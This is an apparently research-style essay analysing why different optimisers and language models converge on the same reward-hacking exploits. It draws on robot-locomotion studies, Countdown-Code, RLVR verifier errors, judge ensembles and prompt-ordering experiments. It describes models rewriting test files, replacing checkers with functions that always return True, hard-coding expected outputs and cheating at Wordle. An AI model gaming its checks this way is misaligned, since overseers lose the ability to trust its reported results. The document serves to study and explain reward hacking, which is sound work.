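Where episodes start and when they end can determine which exploits any optimiser can find. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one step at a time. An exploit worth 1 point is three steps to the left of the robot's start, another worth 5 points is ten steps to the right, and reaching either ends the episode. If the time limit is nine steps, no optimiser can reach the better exploit, so every optimiser that finds an exploit finds the same one. A rule that ends the episode when the robot goes more than five steps to the right of its start has the same effect.

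Without these restrictions, the robot can reach both exploits, but if it moves at random, it still reaches the nearer one first in 10 of 13 episodes. (If the exploits are a steps to the left and b steps to the right, the chance of reaching the left one first is b/(a + b).) If the episodes start one step from the better exploit instead, the randomly moving robot reaches the other one first in only 1 of 13. The reward function is the same in every version.

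### Starting poses

Standard benchmarks for simulated walking start every episode from nearly the same upright pose, and many end the episode when the robot falls. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that policies trained this way work only near the states they visited in training. A two-legged walker moved well until a small push knocked it over, and then it couldn't get up. A swimming robot couldn't turn back after its heading changed.

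The researchers then designed versions in which some episodes began with the robot on the ground or facing a random direction, and the policies learned to get up or turn. These versions also had different rewards and physics and no termination rules, so the varied starts may not fully explain the change. To come closer to isolating their effect, another comparison trained hoppers and walkers in three ways: with termination rules, without termination rules from a narrow range of starts, and without termination rules from varied starts. Each robot was then pushed for half a second. Varied starts were important for the best results.

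Reda and colleagues changed only the starting poses. When the two-legged robot Walker2D trained from nearly identical poses, it scored 2,459 from those poses but only 199 when its joints started anywhere in half of their full range. When it trained on the wider range instead, it scored about 1,790 from those wider starts. Training on wider starts did not help another robot, HalfCheetah, in this way. They suggest that HalfCheetah is so stable after a fall that it soon reaches similar states wherever it starts. Wider starting states therefore don't always expose an optimiser to different situations.

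These experiments measured scores and skills, but Reda and colleagues also used varied starting poses to counter an exploit. When Walker2D got stuck standing still to collect its survival bonus, they first trained it from these poses, then returned to the usual start once it had learned a basic gait. This may help because fixed joint angles that keep an upright robot standing won't necessarily stop one that starts off balance from falling.

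### Time limits

A time limit can create an exploit that would otherwise be worthless. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. Once in B, it cannot leave and loses 1 point at every later step. With a time limit, the best policy is to wait in A and jump on the last step, which earns 1 point. With no limit and a discount factor of 0.9, jumping is worth 1 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −8, so the agent should never jump.

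Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained it with the policy-gradient method PPO in episodes of 300 steps. When the policy could observe the remaining time, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued. It didn't learn this when the policy couldn't observe the time, so the exploit depended on the observations as well as the time limit.

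The dive is optimal only if nothing after step 300 matters. PPO learns an estimate of future reward, and many implementations set this estimate to zero when time runs out, as if the robot had fallen. Pardo and colleagues kept the estimate when time ran out and set it to zero only after real falls. Hopper then learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 200 steps.

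This could confuse a comparison between algorithms. An evolution strategy usually scores whole episodes and has no estimate of what would have come next, so it can't make the same correction. If it learned to dive and the corrected PPO did not, the cause could be how they treat the time limit rather than how they search. Two algorithms could also both learn to dive only because they ignore everything after the limit.

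### Prompts as starting states

Changing the order of a language model's training prompts can affect reward hacking even if the prompts and the reward stay the same. Deng and colleagues compared eight orders of the same programming problems. Four were standard, such as a random order and one that put easy problems first. They designed the other four and selected them using a statistical model of how hacking spreads during training. With these four, hacks took on average 96.6% longer to make up half of the sampled answers. Accuracy before that point was also slightly higher, so the delay wasn't simply due to slower learning.

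Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many of the other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers are available to compete with the hacks.

Reordering is a useful test because it doesn't change the average reward over the full set of prompts, so any difference in outcome must come from the path that training takes. However, the study used only GRPO and measured when hacking became dominant, not which exploit prevailed.

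Shared prompts can also make different models behave alike. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, five language models played three text games in which they could cheat. Most cheated more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Instructions to follow the rules reduced cheating in all five, and an explicit ban on hacking reduced it further, though not to zero. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference.

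Earlier games can also act as a starting state. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept their memory between games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, perhaps partly because it now knew where to find the solution. None of these experiments involved training, so they show how prompts affect existing models but not which exploits an optimiser would reinforce.

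### Features that a network makes easy to use

A network's architecture can lead different training methods to the same behaviour by making some features of the input easier to use than others. Suppose two features both predict a label y perfectly, but the early layers pass on the first at three times the strength. The last layer then receives 3y and y, and its output is:

output = w₁ · 3y + w₂ · y

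Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its input. If both weights start at zero, w₁ stays three times as large as w₂, so the first feature supplies nine times as much of the output as the second, or 90% of the total. An evolution strategy moves in the same direction on average, so it also reaches about 90%. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, rescales the steps so that both weights grow equally, and the first feature supplies 75%. All three methods rely mainly on the first feature, although the second is just as informative.

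Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, favour some visual features over others. They made pictures of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, and trained the networks on sets where two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. Both networks represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. Even before training, a linear classifier could read colour from the networks most accurately, then shape, then texture.

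A network can even rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network one feature that a linear rule could extract and another that required a more complex computation. The network relied mainly on the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time and the harder one was right 90% of the time.

Nonlinearity seems to matter here. In the example with 3y and y, the first feature gets more weight only because the two are equally informative. If neither were perfect and one were more reliable, the squared error would have a single best solution, and a linear model that trained for long enough would reach it however strong each feature was. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives a theoretical account in which a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, can't avoid a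 bias towards easily available features, while a linear network can.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to measure how easy a feature is to learn. The kernel describes how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In the simplest theory, after training time t the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. When it has learned 90% of a pattern with λ = 10, it has learned only about 21% of one with λ = 1. If training stops early, the network will therefore depend mostly on the first pattern.

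A preference shared by several networks does not have to come from their architecture. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, which process images in quite different ways. On pictures of simple shapes, all three strongly preferred colour to the other cues. The paper concludes that the preference depends on the cues and not on the architecture. But all three received images as pixels, from which colour is easy to read, so the shared input encoding could partly explain the preference.

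### Linear and neural policies

Removing the hidden layers changes the architecture more drastically. The resulting linear policy multiplies the robot's sensor readings by a matrix and uses the result as its command. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained such policies with a policy-gradient method and scored 5,234 on the two-legged walker, compared with 5,594 for a neural network trained with TRPO. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies with a simplified evolution strategy. Their best policies for a simulated humanoid averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest published score at the time.

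*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that these benchmarks, which run in MuJoCo, have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning to walk sensibly. If so, the shared simulator may explain why such different policies all score well. The paper bases this impression on the results and does not test it in another simulator.

Policies with similar scores can also behave differently. When Mania and colleagues trained the humanoid with 100 different seeds, some policies hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and others moved in a swirling motion.

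Standing still to collect the survival bonus is easier to compare across studies because it is recognisably the same behaviour in each. Mania and colleagues found it with random search and linear policies. Reda and colleagues found it with TD3 and a neural network, in a different simulator, Bullet. Pardo and colleagues saw Hopper stay in place under PPO when future rewards weren't discounted and the policy couldn't observe the remaining time. Hidden layers can't be the common cause, since the linear policies had none.

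All three cases had a survival bonus, a nearly upright start and a rule that ended the episode after a fall. The humanoid's bonus was 5 points per step, so standing for 1,000 steps earned almost 5,000 points. Rajeswaran and colleagues counted the humanoid task as learned at 5,280.

Removing the bonus affected random search and TD3 differently. Mania and colleagues subtracted it during training, and random search then found ways to walk. When Reda and colleagues set it to zero, TD3 could hardly discover walking, and its policies got stuck on falling forward. Mania and colleagues think the bonus was probably meant to help policies that choose actions at random, since these keep moving anyway. The robots and simulators also differed, so the algorithms may not fully explain the different results.

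### Why one adversarial input fools several networks

This problem has been studied most with adversarial inputs, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Changes designed to fool one network often fool others with different architectures. This could be due to the data or to similarities between the networks, just as a shared exploit could be due to the reward or to a shared setup.

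Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the networks learn the same fragile features of the data. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature in image x. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and fragile if small changes δ can reverse that agreement:

useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

fragile: E[min y · f(x + δ)] < 0

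The minimum is over all the small changes the attacker can make. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalise it for using a feature that satisfies both conditions.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a standard network put them in the wrong class, then labelled them with that class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 63% when the wrong classes were random. Faint traces of ordinary features might account for a little of this. In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible features suggested the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 44%. The fragile features must therefore carry real information about the classes.

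Architecture also affected how easily the networks learned these features. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to make the mislabelled pictures and trained five architectures on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial inputs more often fooled the architectures that did better on ordinary test images. If the data alone determined which fragile features a network learns, the architectures should not have differed in this way.

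However, the adversarial inputs all came from one ResNet-50, so the result could mean that they work best on similar architectures, or that some architectures learn fragile features more readily than others. Generating attacks with each of the five architectures would help distinguish these possibilities. If similarity matters, each network's attacks should work best on the architectures most similar to its own.

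Shared features may not explain every adversarial input. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that didn't transfer to other networks. Other networks also couldn't learn to classify well from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later argued that fragile features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, and used this idea to design attacks that transfer well. This argument also supports an explanation based on the data, but makes fragile features seem less separate from the ones people recognise.

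### Widening the starts and changing the network

To test whether narrow starting states caused a shared exploit, a researcher can retrain with each optimiser from a wider range of starting states and see whether the match rate falls. Wider starts also make the task harder, and a run that learns very little may not find any exploit. On Walker2D, the score fell from 2,459 to 585 when the joints could start anywhere in their full range during both training and testing. Keeping the original start in half of the episodes helps, because the old exploit then remains available.

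If the optimisers switch to a new behaviour when given a wider range of starting states, the researcher should compare its score with the old exploit's, using only the original start. If the new behaviour also scores higher from that start, it was already better under the original objective, and the narrow range of starts probably made it hard to find. If it scores lower, the wider range changed which behaviour is best. For a language model, the researcher can first reorder the prompts, which doesn't change the average reward over the full set, and then replace some of them.

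A test of architecture should keep the network's capacity roughly constant, because Pan and colleagues found that larger networks can learn different exploits. Suppose a robot has 17 sensor readings and 6 joints. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 72,000 parameters, and so does one with a single hidden layer of about 3,000 units. A linear policy has about 100, so if it learned a different exploit from a neural policy, the cause could be either architecture or capacity. When both policies learn the same exploit, as with standing still, neither architecture nor capacity is likely to explain it.

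Networks with equal numbers of parameters may still differ in what they can easily represent. The researcher can check this by training each network to copy the exploit before testing whether the optimisers find it. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar comparison of three types of image classifier, which are trained on images with planted shortcuts and tested with and without the shortcuts. Comparisons between architectures are easiest to interpret when the networks start from random parameters, because changing a language model's architecture also requires new pretrained weights.

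If the exploit changes with the architecture but the optimisers still agree within each architecture, the architecture explains much of their agreement. If the exploit stays the same, that is evidence against this explanation only if the two networks favour different features. The feed-forward network, the ResNet and the transformer all preferred colour, so replacing one with another would leave that preference in place. A researcher can use Hermann and Lampinen's method to measure which features are easiest to read from each untrained network, then choose two networks for which the order differs.

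## How much does a shared pretrained model explain?

Two optimisers that start from the same language model share its architecture and the probabilities that pretraining gave every possible answer, including answers that exploit the grader. If the model often produces a particular exploit, almost any optimiser that starts from it will soon find that exploit and favour it.

### How training amplifies what a model already does

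Suppose a programming problem is too hard for a model to solve honestly. The model produces exploit A in 1% of its answers and exploit B in 0.01%. The grader gives both full marks and gives every other answer zero. If best-of-n sampling breaks ties at random, 100 out of every 101 exploits it returns will be A, on average.

A simplified model of reinforcement learning gives the same result. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of an answer y by a factor that grows with its reward r(y), and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t updates with step size η, the probabilities are:

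pₜ(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(η · t · r(y))

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution. A and B earn the same reward, so A stays 100 times as common as B, and training ends with A in 99% of answers. The two methods therefore nearly always agree. The reward leads both to an exploit, but they favour A only because the base model already did.

If B earns more reward than A, B eventually wins, but this can take a long time. For example, if A earns 0.8 and B earns 1, A overtakes the unrewarded answers when η · t reaches about 6, but B overtakes A only at about 23. Any run that stops between these points ends in A.

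Real training samples a limited number of answers, so a rare exploit may never get started. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of rewarded copies of an exploit per training step its exposure:

exposure = N · p · a

N is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), p is the rate at which the starting model produces the exploit, and a is the rate at which the judge accepts it. In their main runs, no exploit took hold with an exposure below 1.92, or about one rewarded copy per 133 answers. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time an exploit needed to take hold. Without planted answers, the model produced one of the 14 degenerate types in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no exploit took hold in the three control runs.

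The threshold will differ between setups. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the tests from a starting rate of 0.09%. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one attempt.

The exploit that the starting model produces most often doesn't always take hold first. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted one exploit slightly less often than another, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The less frequent exploit took hold first in both runs. In all six runs where a second exploit took hold later, the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most of a GRPO group, the group's average is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only an answer the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

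Deng and colleagues studied an environment where the prompt included a few example tests. At first, many of the answers that passed only these tests were ordinary incorrect programs. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate during training, perhaps because hard-coding passes the visible tests more reliably. A shared base model therefore seems to explain more about which exploit appears first than about which one lasts.

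### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained eight language models on the same hackable task, a number puzzle in which the model must combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two Python files and returns edited versions of both. The file solution.py contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and test.py contains the function that checks the answer.

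The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test file accepts the returned solution, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. An answer counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. The researchers trained the models with GRPO on the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for measurement.

The eight models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Without any prior fine-tuning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six improved at the puzzle. All eight had the same reward, files and algorithm, so these were not enough to produce an exploit within the training time.

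The researchers then added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They collected solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, a common way to filter training data. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini produced unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but several learned to during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, peaked at hack rates of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

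A control run shows that the hacked examples caused the change, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

The share of hacked examples may matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the full set, which contained roughly 187 hacks, but reached about 80% after fine-tuning on a set of 2,000 examples with 100 hacks. However, the full set also trained it on far more honest puzzle solutions.

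Khalifa and colleagues compared the exploits of two of the models, with each model always choosing its most probable next word:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Answers that were hacks | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Hacks that edited the test file | 100% | 0% |
| Hacks that removed the check | 99.97% | 0% |
| Hacks that changed the target | 0% | 100% |
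| Hacks that changed the given numbers | 0% | 6.8% |

In one puzzle, the task was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 7B model replaced the checking function with one that always returns True and left the answer empty. The 3B model calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

Both exploits earn the full proxy reward when they work. Removing the check, if anything, earns it more reliably, because it works even when the arithmetic is wrong, but the 3B model never removed the check in these tests. The two models found the same exploit if it is labelled "edits the files to pass", but not if exploits are labelled by the file attacked, because the models never attacked the same file.

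Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the hacked examples taught the 7B model a particular exploit as well as a general tendency to cheat. This is plausible, since o4-mini's own hacks included altering the checking function. But the 3B model in the comparison also differs in size and training, since GRPO updated all of its parameters but only a small set added to the 7B model. The researchers also fine-tuned the 3B model on hacked examples in another experiment, so checking which file those versions edited would be a cleaner test.

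The models also learned to hack more generally. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, 3% of the 7B model's solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks before any of the training, and 38% were after it. These hacks hard-coded the visible answers rather than rewriting the checker. Two optimisers that start from one contaminated model could therefore both hack a new task, even using an exploit that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

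### Five seeds from one checkpoint

Repeated runs usually start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied such a case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check scores each answer. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following rules in the prompt, but the check tested only the last pair. The prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one error in the earlier pairs, so a model could pass by copying the hint.

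The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the check rejects. They then ran GRPO from the resulting checkpoint with five seeds. The average results on test prompts were:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks as a share of accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

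All three numbers moved in the same direction in all five runs. This agreement is not strong evidence about the reward, because training was realistically bound to find the exploit with any seed. Hacks already made up about 39% of all answers at the checkpoint (56.2% of 69.5%). If that rate were the same for every prompt, a group of eight answers would have only about a 2% chance of containing no hack.

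The seeds changed which prompts and answers GRPO sampled, but all five runs started from the same checkpoint, with the same tendencies. The runs show that the result was not an accident of sampling. They leave open whether the same check would lead to hacking from another checkpoint, and because they share a starting point, they are closer to one observation than to five on that question.

The reward also can't explain by itself why hacks displaced correct answers, because the check gives both the same score. Moya and colleagues derive what decides this in an idealised form of training with very small steps. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, q the share of accepted answers that are hacks, and z the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the average directions in parameter space that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more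 probable. Then:

dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

If the bracket is positive, hacks become more likely relative to correct answers. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term can't be negative, and it grows with q because a larger share of hacks contributes more of the reward signal. The check determines which answers are accepted or rejected, but q and the three directions depend on the model at that moment.

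In a simulated problem with a small neural policy, the researchers kept the check fixed and varied only the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. When hacks started at 10% of accepted answers, the average share of correct answers rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

However, the checkpoint did not make hacking inevitable, because better feedback reversed the outcome from the same starting model. The researchers also ran a version of the language-model training that checked whether accepted answers were actually correct and used the results to adjust each update. This version reached 97.2% correct answers, or 95.2% when it checked only a quarter of the accepted ones.

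### Evolution strategies and GRPO from one model

Changing the algorithm tests more than changing the seed, but the results may still agree because the runs share a base model. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with both an evolution strategy and GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with 100 steps of the evolution strategy and to 74.5% with GRPO.

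On the puzzle task, the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 times as far from the base model as GRPO did. The two changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. These differences might suggest that the methods found unrelated solutions.

Hoy and colleagues explain most of the difference as random drift. In a model with billions of parameters, most of the movement that comes from the evolution strategy's random noise has no effect on the task. If the scores carried no information at all, the expected squared distance after T steps would be:

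α² · T · d / N

Here α is the step size, d the number of parameters and N the number of perturbed copies. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion parameters, the predicted squared distance is about 7,500, so the predicted distance is about 87. The measured distance was 87.28. A meaningless reward would therefore have moved the parameters almost as far.

The small remainder that improved accuracy may resemble GRPO's change, but the drift is too large for a comparison of the two directions to show this. The researchers also averaged the two trained models' parameters in different proportions, and accuracy never dropped sharply between them. They conclude that both solutions lie in the same region of good parameters. Distance in parameter space is therefore poor evidence that two runs reached their behaviour independently.

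The methods still had different side effects. When the researchers trained the models on the tasks in sequence, training on mathematics changed the distribution of chemistry answers by 0.31 nats with the evolution strategy and 0.01 with GRPO (medians over three seeds, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions). An evolution strategy might therefore make an exploit more or less common before training rewards it.

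It may also encounter the base model's exploits at a different rate. In Qiu and colleagues' version, each perturbed copy gives only its most probable answer. An exploit that appears in 1% of sampled answers might not appear until the noise makes it the most probable one. Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy, not exploits, so their results leave open whether the two methods would exploit the reward in the same way.

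### Judges and reward models with a common ancestor

A shared pretrained model can also influence the reward, because the judge is often a language model. The judges that Lyu and colleagues tested included a small reasoning model and a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The original model accepted a lone opening brace as an answer on 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on 37%. The fine-tuned verifier accepted them on 63% and 61%, although it was more accurate on a standard test. When GRPO was run on hard problems from the same three starting models, it exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one, so the difference came from the judge.

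Developers sometimes average several reward models so that an answer can't succeed by fooling only one of them. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that these ensembles work better when their members differ before fine-tuning than when they differ only in the fine-tuning. Even so, some failures remained exploitable in every member.

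Afrin and Shihab explain this by splitting each judge's error into a part that all J judges share and a part u that is independent for each judge. As with correlated optimisers, averaging shrinks only the independent part. If both parts have variance 0.5, a single judge has an error variance of 1, and even 100 judges reduce it only to 0.505. The shared part doesn't contribute to disagreement either:

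expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

The judges can therefore all confidently overrate the same answer.

The judges' scores alone can't reveal their shared error, because the scores would be the same if an answer were better by some amount h and every judge's error were lower by h. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as the result of running a program. In one audit by Afrin and Shihab, four judges gave about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Their data can't show whether judges from different model families share fewer errors, because both of their two-judge ensembles came from a single family.

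A shared pretrained model can mislead a researcher who changes the reward to test why optimisers converged. Suppose two optimisers find the same exploit, and both find it again after the researcher replaces the reward model with another one fine-tuned from the same base. This result doesn't rule out the reward as the cause, because the new reward model may have inherited the same error as the old one, in which case the relevant part of the reward never changed.

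### Different base models, similar training text

Some exploits still appear when the base model changes. *From Rebound to Remedy* used GRPO to train Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems where they could overwrite the tests. Both models went through the same three stages with each of five seeds. At first they often rewrote the tests but included real checks, which their own solutions failed. Next they tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. Finally they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, which always pass.

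After training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its answers and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. Two Qwen3 models trained in the same environment also hacked in more than 75%. The models' agreement on print statements is fairly specific, since the Qwen model in *Steering RL Training* wrote six kinds of fake test in a similar environment. The base model still affected whether hacking became dominant. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept producing honest solutions, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and returned to hacking.

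However, these two models don't provide fully independent evidence. The researchers chose them partly because they came out at about the same time, when the available pretraining data were similar. This makes the models easier to compare, but it also makes them more likely to have been trained on the same text. Both were probably trained on a lot of test code, including tests that only print a message, and perhaps on discussions of how to cheat automatic graders. A habit learned from the same web pages could lead models from different companies to the same exploit, even if the reward doesn't favour one exploit over another.

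*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that task structure explained much more of the variation in hacking among 17 models than the choice of model did. The tasks' rewards could be the reason, but the paper also notes that the most frequently hacked tasks resemble familiar scientific exploits, which the models may have read about.

Other comparisons show large differences between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS did it more readily, so an optimiser that starts from GPT-OSS would come across exploits more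 often.

Related models can also differ widely in how often they hack. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling trained with reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, gives the exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. A shared pretrained model therefore doesn't determine how often a model hacks, and later training can matter as much.

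### What a change of base model can establish

If the model only writes an answer, replacing the base model doesn't change the effective objective, because the prompts and grader stay the same and any given answer earns the same score as before. So if both optimisers then switch to a different exploit, a changed objective can't be the reason, although it could be if the simulator or action space had been changed instead.

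If the optimisers still find the old exploit after the researcher replaces the base model, the evidence favours the reward explanation over a peculiarity of the first model. In the earlier example with three explanations, the reward explanation was twice as probable as the base-model explanation after the researcher had replaced the simulator. Suppose the probability that the optimisers still agree on the old exploit with a new base model is 0.8 under the reward explanation and 0.1 under the base-model explanation. If they do agree, the reward explanation becomes 16 times as probable as the base-model explanation. But if the two base models were trained on much of the same text, the new one may well have the same tendency. If this raises the 0.1 to 0.5, the reward explanation becomes only 3.2 times as probable.

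If the old exploit disappears with the new model, that model may have almost never produced it before training, or it may solve the task so well that hacking offers little advantage. A researcher can distinguish these cases by sampling answers from both models before training and measuring how often each produces the exploit and solves the task.

A more informative test uses two base models that produce the exploits in opposite orders of frequency. Suppose the first produces exploit A ten times as often as B, the second produces B ten times as often as A, and the grader accepts both equally often. If the optimisers find A from the first model and B from the second, the base model decides which exploit they reach. If they find A from both, something else favours A. Where no such pair of models exists, fine-tuning can create one. In their main runs, Lyu and colleagues planted each type of degenerate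 answer in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples and rotated these shares across three starting models, which reversed the frequency order of some pairs of answer types. The runs should be long enough for a better-rewarded exploit to overtake a more common one, and the researcher should record both the first and last exploits.

Shared training text is harder to rule out, because developers rarely publish everything their models were trained on. One solution is to invent an exploit for the experiment. In some of EleutherAI's problems, the grader accepts any program that contains a particular string in a comment, and the problem description includes a hint about this. If optimisers that start from different base models converge on a newly invented exploit of this kind, the models can't have learned it from a common source. Each experiment needs a new exploit, since later models may be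 trained on the published ones.

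## When have algorithms found different exploits in the same task?

Two algorithms trained on the same task can differ in three ways: one finds an exploit while the other finds none, both find the same exploit at different rates, or each finds a different exploit. Only the third is a full counterexample to exploit convergence. An algorithm that finds no exploit might have found the same one as the other algorithm with more training. Several recent comparisons show that algorithms differ in whether or how often they hack, but give little evidence that the algorithms favour different exploits.

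A match rate mixes these differences together. Let h_A be the probability that a run of algorithm A hacks at all, and q_A(e) the probability that a run of A that hacks ends in exploit e. Then:

match rate between A and B = h_A · h_B · Σ q_A(e) · q_B(e)

Suppose A hacks in 90% of runs and B in 10%, and both always use the same exploit when they hack. The match rate between them is 0.09, far below the average of the rates within them (0.81 and 0.01), which is 0.41. The gap comes from how often each algorithm hacks, since both find the same exploit. To check for different exploits, a researcher can calculate Σ q_A(e) · q_B(e) using only the runs that hacked. The sum is 1 here, and it would be 0 if the algorithms had no exploit in common.

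The same algorithm can also find different exploits in the same task. One evolution strategy found two in Q*bert, and GRPO found different ones in Countdown-Code when it trained two different base models.

### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with GRPO on a reward that depended only on length. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions concisely, and compared the number of characters in each answer with the number in a short reference answer:

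reward = −|length of answer − length of reference answer|

The training set had only two prompts, with the reference answers "8" and "No". Each setting had four runs with different seeds, and each run lasted 1,000 updates. Both methods generated 30 answers per prompt at each update.

GRPO can include a KL penalty, which reduces the reward by β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. When β was 0 or 0.01, in some GRPO runs the model learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols instead of words. Larger values of β prevented this. The evolution strategy had no KL penalty and never hacked the reward.

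These are the settings with an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs:

| Method | Did any run hack? | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | Yes | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | Yes | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | No | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | No | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | No | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
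| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | No | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

Qiu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that 1 is a perfect match in length and 0 is a difference of 2,000 characters. They excluded runs with reward hacking from the averages, so the first two rows describe only GRPO runs without it.

A model that exploited the reward by answering each of the eight test questions with a single arbitrary character would miss the reference lengths by 1.9 characters on average and score about 0.999. The better evolution strategy setting scored 0.919, which corresponds to a difference of about 160 characters. Nonsense would therefore have scored higher than anything in the table. But short correct answers would have scored a perfect 1, so the reward does not favour nonsense over them. The kind of short answer a run settles on must therefore depend on the search and the base model.

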